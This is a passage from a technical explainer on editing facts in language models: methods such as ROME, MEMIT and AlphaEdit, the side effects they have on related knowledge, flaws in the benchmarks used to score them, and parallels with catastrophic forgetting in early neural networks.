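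A larger sample leaves fewer directions free for an edit. GPT-J has 16,384 hidden units in each MLP layer, so 16,384 independent keys would leave no direction free, and AlphaEdit samples 100,000. An edit is still possible only because many directions are nearly unused and AlphaEdit treats them as free, using a cut-off of 0.01, so the protection is approximate in practice. As before, protection also makes the weight change larger. In the ape example, the sum of squared weights is 7/9, compared with 1/3 without protection.

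### A reproduction of AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and scored 98.9% on success and 94.2% on paraphrase, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment with the original code. They used the three original models and five others, with 2,000 CounterFact edits to each in batches of 100:

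| Model | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 96.1% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 88.8% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
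| Gemma-2 2B | 45.3% | 48.2% | 86.1% | 55.2% |

The first three rows closely match the original results. They also show the limits of the guarantee, since specificity fell by 8 to 21 points even though the method is designed to leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys at one matrix. The neighbouring subjects in CounterFact may not be in the sample, and an edit to several layers also changes the keys at the later ones.

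Phi-3 scored close to chance even before any edit, and it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly the same probability when only "Paris" was right, so its result is little evidence about AlphaEdit. Gemma-2 worked normally before editing. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that its result is explained by a normalisation step after its MLP layers, which rescales their output so that a change in the weights no longer adds the intended vector to the running sum.

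Suresh and Hariharan also continued the series of edits on four models. At 5,000 edits, success was between 48% and 50% on all four, again no better than chance. At 10,000 edits, it had returned to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B. They do not determine whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation was faulty. Further edits are unlikely to repair a damaged model, so the scores at 5,000 edits may be unreliable.

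More seriously, the edited models often generated incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits, when their probability scores were excellent. Part of the cause was a faulty text-generation function in the published code. Replacing it improved the results for the unedited models but not for the edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or the editing.

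### Choosing what to stop protecting

The shortage of free directions is worse when an editor has to protect several kinds of knowledge, such as facts, translations and safety-related behaviour. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, present a method for this case. Each domain has its own sample of preserved keys and leaves its own set of directions free, and an edit that respects two domains can use only the directions that both leave free. Their Conflict Index measures the loss:

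conflict = 1 − (dimensions free in both) / (dimensions free in the more restrictive domain).

If one domain leaves 1,000 dimensions free, another leaves 800, and they share 200, the conflict is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. MuEdit averages this figure over the edited layers and orders the domains so that adjacent ones conflict as little as possible. By default, each edit protects only the two domains just before it in the sequence. If two domains still conflict too much, MuEdit drops the least-used directions from one domain's sample and stops protecting them.

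Liang and colleagues report that MuEdit achieves better final performance than earlier methods across five domains and three models. The gain comes from choosing carefully what to leave unprotected, so the shortage of room remains.

### Leaving the weights alone

An editor can avoid the problem by leaving W as it is and storing the new fact in an added memory. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) surveys several designs. SERAC uses a classifier to detect questions about a stored edit and sends them to a separate small model. GRACE keeps a table of corrected activations that replace the model's own when an input is similar to an edited one. T-Patcher adds one new unit for each edit. Other methods retrieve the new fact and put it in the prompt.

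Such an edit is easy to remove, and it doesn't change the answers to questions that don't trigger the memory. But it is hard to choose what should trigger it. If only inputs very close to the original do, the model gives the old answer to a reworded question. If the trigger is broader, the model may give the tower's new city when asked about the Louvre. Editing a weight matrix also involves this tradeoff between covering paraphrases and leaving related facts unchanged, but here the editor can adjust the trigger directly.

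### What the scores miss

CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if it would answer "London". The paraphrase score has the same weakness, and it tests rewordings of the edited statement but not its implications, such as which country the tower is in. Neither score measures the quality of longer text. Meng and colleagues had 15 volunteers compare text from versions of GPT-2 XL edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers found the ROME text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, and the automatic scores had not shown this loss of fluency.

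Specificity can miss large changes. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mainly criticise the comparison of two answers because it detects only a shift towards the new one. If an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also makes the model place the Louvre in Berlin, the edit still passes the test on the Louvre as long as Paris remains more probable than Rome.

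The choice of test questions matters just as much. In zsRE, another common test set, specificity is accuracy on a randomly chosen unrelated question. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered this accuracy only from 24.2% to 23.2%, which suggests almost no damage. But fine-tuning lowered specificity on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects from 78.1% to 40.4%. Meng and colleagues conclude that random questions are a poor measure because the damage mostly affects related subjects.

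Scoring answers against a fixed text is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues gave 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset, and just 0.5% of those matched the expected wording exactly. For example, "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

A common alternative is to score each token separately while feeding the model the correct answer so far, a procedure called teacher forcing. Under this procedure, the model scored 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on those it had answered incorrectly. Once the model has received "Massachusetts", it can predict "Institute of Technology" from that word alone. These scores are too close for the measure to show reliably whether an edit has preserved knowledge.

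Liu and colleagues propose measuring how much an edit changes the model's probabilities for the next token after a question. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It detects small shifts as well as large ones, such as the model now placing the Louvre in Berlin. But it doesn't show whether a change was desirable, so someone still has to choose questions whose answers should have stayed the same.

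### When the model has to answer freely

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models give the new answer in ordinary question answering. They took questions from three established datasets that models had answered incorrectly, edited the right answers into those models, and asked again. With Llama-2 7B, six editing methods succeeded on 38.5% of questions on average, while the usual scoring gives about 96%. Two methods that add a memory, GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), lower the average, and the other four average 52%.

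To find the causes, Yang and colleagues varied the conditions of the test on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring of single tokens | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
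| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs until the model ends it | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

GRACE loses most of its score when instructions precede the question, as expected, because its memory responds only to inputs very close to the original. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT have their largest drop in the last row. The usual scoring cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which leaves out anything the model would have written next. Without the cut, some edited models kept repeating the answer and others contradicted it. One model that had learned when April Fools' Day ends replied "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

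Part of the last drop therefore occurs because the model gives the right answer but then keeps generating text. The reply is still wrong or unusable for someone using the model, but the row above is the fairer measure of whether the edit stored the fact. In that row, models edited with ROME and MEMIT still give the new answer to 70% to 78% of the questions.

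## Which other facts change, and why

An edit should also change the facts that follow from the new fact and leave all others the same. The person making the edit usually states only the new fact, so the editing method has to get both kinds right without a list of either.

### Required, forbidden and undetermined changes

Suppose an editor changes the birthplace of the engineer Gustave Eiffel from Dijon to London. Some answers should now change, some should not, and the edit leaves others open:

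| Question | Answer after the edit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| In which country was Eiffel born? | The United Kingdom | Required |
| Which river runs through his city of birth? | The Thames | Required |
| In which year was he born? | 1832, as before | Forbidden |
| In which country is Dijon? | France, as before | Forbidden |
| What was his first language? | French or English | Undetermined |
| What was his nationality? | French or British | Undetermined |

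In the open cases, whether a fact should change depends on what the edit means. If changing Eiffel's birthplace to London corrects an error in the records, he was a Frenchman who happened to be born there, and the rest of his biography stays the same. If the edit describes a different past, in which his parents lived in London, he might have grown up speaking English and never worked in Paris.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that credits Reggie Miller instead of Michael Jordan with basketball's 1998 Most Valuable Player award. It is unclear whether the model should then conclude that Jordan's team never reached that year's finals, or whether the slogan "Be like Mike" should become "Be like Reggie". Changes to such facts therefore count as neither success nor damage.

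### Tests of the consequences

RippleEdits, the set of test questions that Cohen and colleagues built in 2023, covers six kinds of related fact. Most of them apply to Eiffel's birthplace:

- *Logical generalisation* covers facts that follow by a rule. If London is in the United Kingdom, so is Eiffel's birthplace.
- *Compositionality I* combines the edit with a fact about the new object, such as the river that runs through London.
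- *Compositionality II* reaches the edit from another subject, for example by asking where the founder of Eiffel's company was born.
- *Subject aliasing* uses another name for the subject, such as Alexandre Gustave Eiffel.
- *Relation specificity* covers other facts about the subject that should stay, such as his mother's name.
- *Preservation* applies only where several answers can be true at once, as with siblings.

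This scheme doesn't allow for facts that an edit leaves undetermined. For each relation, the handwritten rules either supply a new answer or require the old one, so whoever writes them has to decide in advance whether, for example, changing a person's birthplace also changes their nationality.

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits, with about 19 to 27 questions for each. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge, so a wrong answer can't be due to ignorance. They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. In GPT-2 XL, the shares of right answers were low for all three:

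| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

The last column is the most worrying, because the model got more than six in ten of these questions wrong after the edit, though it had answered them correctly before and the right answers had not changed. Accuracy on aliases was much higher, at least 87% for every model and method.

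Models were less likely to draw the logical conclusions of an edit when its subject was well known. After ROME edited GPT-J, the model drew the right conclusion in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject.

In a manual review of 200 ROME failures on each of three models, the old answer survived in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or irrelevant answer, or something like "unknown". So the edit usually affected the related fact, but without producing a correct answer.

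In 2026, Huang and colleagues measured both demands on these edits together. They applied single edits to GPT-J with five methods, then checked one group of facts that should have changed and another that should have stayed the same. On average, 63% of the first group changed correctly, but the model lost 65% of the second. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, lost the most (71%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, lost the least (54%) and made the most required changes (68%).

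These losses are much larger than the roughly four-point drop in specificity that Meng and colleagues measured on CounterFact for ROME on the same model, but the tests differ. Huang and colleagues test facts closer to the edit, including other properties of the same subject, while CounterFact covers other subjects. They also require the model to give the old answer, rather than only comparing the probabilities of two answers as CounterFact does.

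### The new answer in the wrong place

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors that help explain these results. The researchers edited models to make the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked which language he speaks, the edited models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".

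Both errors are consistent with how an edit changes a single matrix. The edit adds the same vector to the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one, in an amount that depends on the overlap. A vector that makes "Syria" more probable tends to do so whatever the question is. For the model to answer "Arabic", later layers have to treat the new vector as a country and look up its language, but the editor optimised the vector only to produce the word "Syria".

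Huang and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. They divided edits into three equal groups by how similar the edited key was to the keys of facts that should change with it. These facts changed as required most often at moderate similarity. At high similarity they did so less often when the facts needed different new answers, presumably because one shared change can't produce both. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were more similar to the edited key, and also when their keys lay close together.

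Qin and colleagues wanted to predict, before an edit, which related facts would change with it. For each fact, they computed the gradient of the answer's probability, which lists how fast that probability would change with each weight in the model. Their measure, gradient similarity (GradSim), is the cosine of the angle between two facts' gradients. It is 1 if the same weight changes raise the probability of both answers and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

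Qin and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B. Related facts that should have changed were more likely to do so when their gradients were more similar to the edited fact's, with a correlation of up to 0.85. But the researchers found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

The algebra suggests why. For one weight matrix at one position, the gradient is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the direction in which the matrix's output would have to move to raise the answer's probability fastest. The similarity of two such gradients is

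cos(k, k′) × cos(g, g′).

Suppose two facts have the same key, but g and g′ are at right angles. Their gradient similarity is then 0, although an edit to one changes the matrix's output for the other by the full amount. Gradient similarity can show whether a small change would help a particular answer, but it can miss a large disturbance in another direction. The similarity of the keys alone should be a better predictor of disturbance of any kind.

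### Similar patterns before the edit

Hinton and colleagues claimed that similar patterns share the effects of a weight change. If so, the similarity of two facts' patterns before an edit should predict how much editing one disturbs the other. Baser and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026, four decades after the original claim, and their experiment is the most direct check of that claim in language models.

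The CLaRE study collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each fact, it ran the prompt through the model and recorded the running sum at the subject's last token, at the deepest layer that causal tracing had linked to facts (layer 9 in GPT-J, for example). The CLaRE score for two facts is the cosine between their vectors. Computing it requires no gradients, so the study could compare every pair of facts in the collection.

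They then chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models. In each pair, they edited one fact and used the other as a control. They used two measures of the disturbance to the control, the distance between the model's scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit, and the absolute change in the log-probability of the control's original answer. They repeated this with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods that restrain the weight change, PRUNE and RECT.

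The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a more similar pair always has the larger disturbance and around 0 if similarity makes no difference. Each range covers five methods and both measures of disturbance:

| Model | CLaRE | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

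The figures for Llama 3 are less certain than they look. The main comparison gives 0.80 to 0.88, but a second analysis, which compares layers, gives 0.62 to 0.71 for the same measurement on the same pairs. Baser and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even the lower figures are well above those for gradient similarity.

Pairs of facts with a similarity below about 0.7 showed little disturbance, but above that level it grew steeply. Baser and colleagues suggest that facts within an angle of about 45 degrees share part of the same subspace. There may be a simpler reason. Most pairs in the collection had a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, far more than random vectors of this length would have, so the vectors probably share a large common component. ROME and its relatives give less weight to directions that ordinary keys use heavily, so an edit would affect another fact only to the extent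 that the similarity between the two exceeds that common level.

### Similar patterns, different topics

Facts about different things can have similar patterns. Baser and colleagues linked every pair of facts with a similarity above 0.7 and looked for clusters. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The fact that Kate Winslet is a citizen of the United Kingdom was linked to 1,257 others, or 11% of the collection. Someone editing Winslet's citizenship would be unlikely to think of all these facts when choosing which ones to protect.

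Some of this similarity may come from wording. In a prompt such as "The place of birth of Audrey Hepburn is", the relation comes before the name, so the vector at the name can reflect both. Two prompts with the same template could then have similar vectors even if their subjects have little in common. Conversely, the same fact can have very different patterns in two languages. When Qin and colleagues edited a model for Chinese and English, gradient similarities between the languages were mostly near zero, and edits in one language carried over poorly to the other.

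High similarity doesn't guarantee damage either. Baser and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give London as the capital of Denmark. The fact about Sweden's capital had a similarity of 0.88 to the edited fact, but the log-probability of "Stockholm" changed by only 0.07. They list five more pairs as examples of high similarity and minimal disturbance, but those changes are not so small. After an edit made English the official language of Germany, the log-probability of "Polish" for Poland changed by 1.43, which is a factor of about four in probability if the logarithms are natural.

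Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances under AlphaEdit, which tends to produce a higher correlation than choosing pairs at random. Facts about the same subject have similar patterns and are also disturbed most by edits, so part of the correlation may only reflect whether a pair shares a subject. Neither measure shows whether a change was desirable or large enough to alter the answer.

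Baser and colleagues call their analysis correlational. In a single matrix, overlap between keys provably carries a change from one fact to another. But the effect on the final answer also depends on the computation that follows, including any change in what later attention layers pick up. To show that similarity causes the disturbance, an experimenter would have to vary the similarity between two patterns, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the edit.

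### Drift beyond any list of facts

Even a collection of 11,427 facts covers little of what a model has learned. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested inputs that don't correspond to any listed fact. They took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, producing 6,000 artificial inputs near the originals. They fed each input to the model before and after editing and computed the cosine between the two final vectors. This requires no correct answers because it only checks whether the model still processes the same input in the same way.

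After 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit, the edit success rate was 99.6%, but the average cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors before and after editing was 0.68 on the noisy inputs and 0.76 on real prompts related to the edited facts. GPT-J was more stable, with 0.87 on the noisy inputs and 0.83 on the related prompts. The test shows that GPT-2 XL's internal vectors moved considerably on inputs that benchmark questions don't cover. However, a cosine of 0.68 does not mean that 32% of answers changed, and some of the noisy inputs may not resemble any text a user would type.

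Liu and colleagues also used such inputs during editing, penalising any change in the model's predictions on them. In Llama 3 8B, this raised AlphaEdit's specificity from 77.2% to 80.0% but lowered its paraphrase score from 91.8% to 90.4%. In a separate series of tests, strengthening the penalty tenfold raised specificity by about two points and lowered the paraphrase and success scores by about one point each. This is the conflict between paraphrases and neighbouring facts expected from the arithmetic.

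### Damage to facts about the same subject

Nobody knows exactly which facts a ready-made language model has learned or how often each appeared in its training data. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this problem by training small GPT-2 models only on invented facts. The facts connected 200 entities through 50 relations, and each was a three-token sentence made up of a subject, a relation and an object. One set of facts spread the connections evenly over the entities, while in the other a few entities had very many connections and most had few, as is common in real data. After the models had learned about 99% of the facts, Takahashi and colleagues edited the models with ROME.

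At least 99% of facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject stayed unchanged. Among facts with the same subject, only 17% to 57% stayed unchanged, depending on the model.

The design of the sentences largely explains this contrast. The subject always comes first, so all facts about it share one key, as they did for the Eiffel Tower. ROME therefore changes the matrix's output for all of them by the full amount, and the model still recalls the other facts only if later layers can retrieve them from the new vector.

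The experiment also shows how lenient the usual specificity score is. In the 12-layer model trained on the uneven set, the old answer still scored higher than the new one for 82% of the facts about the same subject, but the model gave the old answer for only 25%. So for most of the lost facts, the model gave an answer other than the edited object.

Edits to well-connected subjects did the most damage. In the uneven set, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the fall in accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.94. If an edit mainly harms facts about its own subject, this may be partly because well-connected subjects have more facts that can be damaged. Edits that moved the subject's vector further also tended to do more damage, except in the 24-layer model trained on the uneven set.

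Takahashi and colleagues then compared the facts about the edited subject that were damaged with those that weren't. In all six models, the relation vectors of damaged facts were more similar to the edited relation's vector. In one model, for example, the average similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for the others. They also report that damaged facts have objects in more crowded regions of the vector space, but most of the differences are tiny and in one model the difference is reversed. A third measure, called distortion, divides how far the edit moved a fact's final vector by how far it moved the subject's vector. Damaged facts scored higher in every model, but this is close to true by definition, since a fact whose final vector moves further is more likely to get a new answer.

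Overlap alone may not fully explain which facts change. Takahashi and colleagues measured how strongly the weight change acted on each fact at the edited layer. In the 24-layer model trained on the uneven set, the averages were similar: 5.9 for facts with the same subject and 4.7 for facts with the same relation. Yet only 17% of the same-subject facts survived, compared with 99.8% of the same-relation facts.

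### Broken rings

The experiments so far measure damage to individual facts, but facts also form larger structures. For example, the months of the year form a cycle, and Nishi and colleagues show that the vectors for the twelve months in the language model Llama 3.1 405B form a ring. If a model uses such a structure to answer many questions, an edit that deforms it could damage all of those answers.

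To study this, Nishi and colleagues arranged 2,048 invented entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Each relation linked an entity to a neighbour up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks along these relations. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen and did well on facts it could only infer, such as combinations of two steps. Its internal vectors formed rings that matched the order of the entities.

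They then edited single facts, mostly with ROME, and measured how far the internal arrangement had changed:

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖.

D is the table of distances between every pair of entity vectors before the edit, D* is the same table after the edit, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. R is 0 if every distance stays the same. Nishi and colleagues call a large distortion of these distances representation shattering.

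Even edits that corrected the model's factual errors lowered the model's recall by about 22 percentage points on average. Recall fell by almost the same amount in all three rings, although each edit concerned only one of them. Across these edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

The false edits showed how much depends on the size of the requested change. Nishi and colleagues replaced a correct neighbour with an entity one to four places further along the ring. The figures below are for a ring that the edit did not concern and that the editing procedure was supposed to protect:

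| Distance between old and new answer | Distortion R | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.8 | −2 points |
| 2 places | 20.8 | −67 points |
| 3 places | 25.3 | −75 points |
| 4 places | 27.3 | −75 points |

Taken at face value, an R of 27 means that the distances changed by many times their original size, so these edits did far more than bend the rings. Nishi and colleagues consider the experiment close to a direct intervention on the geometry, since they chose how distant each new answer was, but they do not claim to have proved that shattering causes the loss. A more distant answer also requires a larger weight change, which could damage the model's answers and its geometry separately.

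The researchers found a milder version of this effect in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, whose answers were one, two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model did worse on a general test of reasoning. Here, part of the damage could come from making so many edits to the same twelve months.

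### Overlapping patterns or crude editing

Nishi and colleagues attribute the fragility of edited models to the entangled, compressed way they store facts. Another possible explanation is that the model could absorb the new fact without harm, but current methods insert it clumsily. If overlap between stored facts is the main cause, an edit should do more damage to facts whose patterns are more similar to the edited fact's, whichever method is used, and the damage should shrink in a wider model that stores the same facts. If crude editing is the main cause, different methods should do very different amounts of damage when they make the same edit to the same model.

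The CLaRE results support the first prediction, since similarity predicted disturbance for all five methods. But these methods are closely related and all change the second matrix of MLP layers, so they could share a weakness. The methods also differed in how much they disturbed similar facts. Baser and colleagues saw stronger and wider effects with ROME and PRUNE than with MEMIT and RECT.

The two experiments on invented facts fit the prediction about width. Takahashi and colleagues' models stored 200 entities, and standard GPT-2 models of those sizes have vectors with 768 or more dimensions. With that many dimensions, the keys of different subjects can easily be almost orthogonal, and the damage was almost entirely limited to the edited subject. Nishi and colleagues' model stored 2,048 entities in vectors with only 24 dimensions. Random vectors with 24 dimensions typically overlap by about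 0.2, compared with less than 0.04 for 768 dimensions, and the damage spread to every ring. The experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other evidence suggests that the editing methods cause some of the side effects. Many facts about the same subject are lost largely because the methods edit at the subject's token. Huang and colleagues developed a method that chooses the new values for the edited fact and its neighbours together, and makes smaller changes where a key lies close to one that should be protected. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 839 edits in batches of ten. Relation specificity was 36% with ROME, 56% with AlphaEdit and 72% with their method. Part of the gain came from refusing about 4% of the edits as too risky, but without refusals the score was still 67%. Every method started from the same model with the same overlaps, so the differences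 must come from the editing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding out more of the related facts would make the test stronger.

The effects of the two causes also multiply, as the formula for a single matrix shows. Overlap determines which other facts an edit can affect, while the method and the requested edit determine how much the weights change. In the ring experiment, a change of one place lowered recall by 2 points and a change of four places lowered it by 75, although the model was equally crowded in both cases.

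Overlap does not make damage inevitable either. Garcia and colleagues avoided nearly all of it when they retrained a whole MLP layer on a complete list of facts. An editor without such a list has to guess what to protect, and a wrong guess can harm more facts when the patterns overlap more. To separate the effects of overlap from those of editing, an experimenter could train models of several widths on the same facts and make the same single edits to each with several methods. Damage that shrinks with width under every method would be due to overlap, while differences between methods at the same width would be due to the editing.

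## What happens when edits accumulate

An edit that moves an unrelated value by 1.6% of the intended change is usually harmless, but a long series of such edits can make the model lose the fact that depends on that value. The disturbances add up, and each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have altered.

Suppose the keys in a matrix are random and typically overlap by 1/64, as in the earlier estimate for Llama-2 7B, and each edit is meant to change a value by 1. If the disturbances point in random directions, n edits typically move the value of an unedited key by √n/64. But they also move the values of keys that the editor has yet to change. If the editor chose all the new values in advance, each later edit has to undo this movement too. That makes the edit larger, and a larger edit disturbs other values more. With p for the typical overlap, the total movement becomes

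√((1 + p²)ⁿ − 1).

| Number of edits | Movement if all edits are the same size | Movement if each edit also undoes earlier disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 3.24 |
| 20,000 | 2.21 | 11.4 |

The two columns hardly differ for the first thousand edits. By 20,000 edits, the growing size of the edits has made the damage five times as large. These figures are not forecasts for a real model, because real keys overlap unevenly and because methods such as ROME compute each new value from the model's current state and may leave some earlier damage in place.

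### Forgetting how to add 1

Psychologists studied this problem long before anyone edited a language model. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes the network as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit was represented by three neighbouring active units in a row of 12 input units, and consecutive digits shared two of them. The other four input units indicated the operation, such as addition.

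McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a 1, until it made no mistakes. They then switched to the 17 sums that include a 2. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

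Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with two sets of 16 sums with none in common. One pass through the second set reduced the average number of correct answers on the first from 16 to 8.6, and five passes reduced it to 2.8. Results were similar with 13, 25 or 50 hidden units, so a larger hidden layer alone did not help.

The sums overlap heavily. For example, 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 share five of their six active digit units as well as the unit for addition, but have different answers. Unless the hidden layer separates them, training on one strongly affects the other. Hinton and colleagues' argument that many small changes mostly cancel out applies to unrelated patterns, but these are closely related.

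People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In a classic experiment, people learn a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" and "banana". *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reports that people can still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost almost the whole first list before it got any of the second list right.

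### Reducing the overlap

One remedy is to make the patterns overlap less. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed activation sharpening. At each training step, this method slightly raises the activity of the one or two most active hidden units, lowers the activity of the rest, and then adjusts the incoming weights so that the change lasts. Each item ends up with a few strongly active units, and different items are less likely to share them.

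French tested this on networks with eight hidden units, which learned 11 associations and then a twelfth. He measured the damage by how much training the network needed to relearn one of the first 11. An ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average, compared with 81 when the method sharpened one unit and 53 when it sharpened two. Sharpening four units gave no benefit.

Sharpening also reduces generalisation, which depends on the same overlap. French expected some loss but had not yet measured it. In his 1999 review, he reported that sparse patterns made networks worse at handling new examples and at telling items apart.

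### Rehearsing old items

Another remedy keeps the overlap but repeats old items during new training. Hetherington and Seidenberg point out that children still see sums with a 1 after they start practising sums with a 2. They trained a network in five stages, gradually adding new sets of sums and phasing out old ones. The sums with a 1 appeared in the first four stages. After 35 more passes without them (2,730 training trials on other sums), the network still got 91% of them right.

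Rehearsal lets the network keep generalising, because related items can still share units. But it takes more training and requires the old items to be available. In 1995, Anthony Robins tried replacing the old items with ones generated by the network itself. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs into the new training. The pairs can stand in for the old items because they sample what the network has learned to compute. This reduces forgetting considerably, though less than rehearsing the original items does. Editing methods that preserve a model's outputs for a sample of ordinary text rely on a similar idea.

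### A fast memory and a slow memory

McClelland and colleagues show why rehearsal takes time. They trained a network on facts about eight plants and animals, such as robins, canaries and salmon, and then taught it about penguins, birds that can swim but can't fly. When they presented only the new facts, the network learned them quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers worsened most for birds and improved slightly for fish, which do swim and don't fly. When the researchers mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned the new facts much more slowly, but they interfered only slightly with what it had already learned.

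Learning slowly also helps a network find out what is generally true. Suppose a weight w is meant to estimate the average of some quantity, and each new observation x changes it by

ε(x − w),

where ε is the learning rate. After n more observations, a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of an observation's original effect remains. If ε is 0.5, one observation moves the weight halfway to its own value, but only 0.1% of that effect remains ten observations later. If ε is 0.01, about 90% of the effect remains, but the observation moved the weight by only 1% of the distance in the first place. One learning rate can't suit both remembering a single event at once and averaging over many.

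McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain solves this problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus learns new events quickly, storing them in patterns that overlap little. It then reactivates these memories many times, mixed with other experience, and the neocortex gradually builds them into its general knowledge. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus can destroy recent memories but leave old ones intact. In two experiments with rats, damage within a day of an experience reduced later performance to chance, but damage after a longer delay did much less harm.

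This arrangement postpones generalisation, because a new fact held only in the fast memory has little effect on how the slow memory handles related items. Methods such as GRACE, which store a language model's edits in an added memory, resemble a fast system with no slow system to learn from it. Repeatedly editing the weights is more like teaching the network only about penguins.

### Language models after many edits

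*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a similar collapse in edited language models, which happens in two phases. At first, a model gradually forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses almost everything, including its earlier edits and the ability to write coherent text or take new edits. The paper therefore recommends testing models on earlier edits and other tasks throughout a series of edits, as well as on the latest edit.

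Newer methods delay the damage. Suresh and Hariharan found that general abilities stayed largely stable for the first 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but by 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

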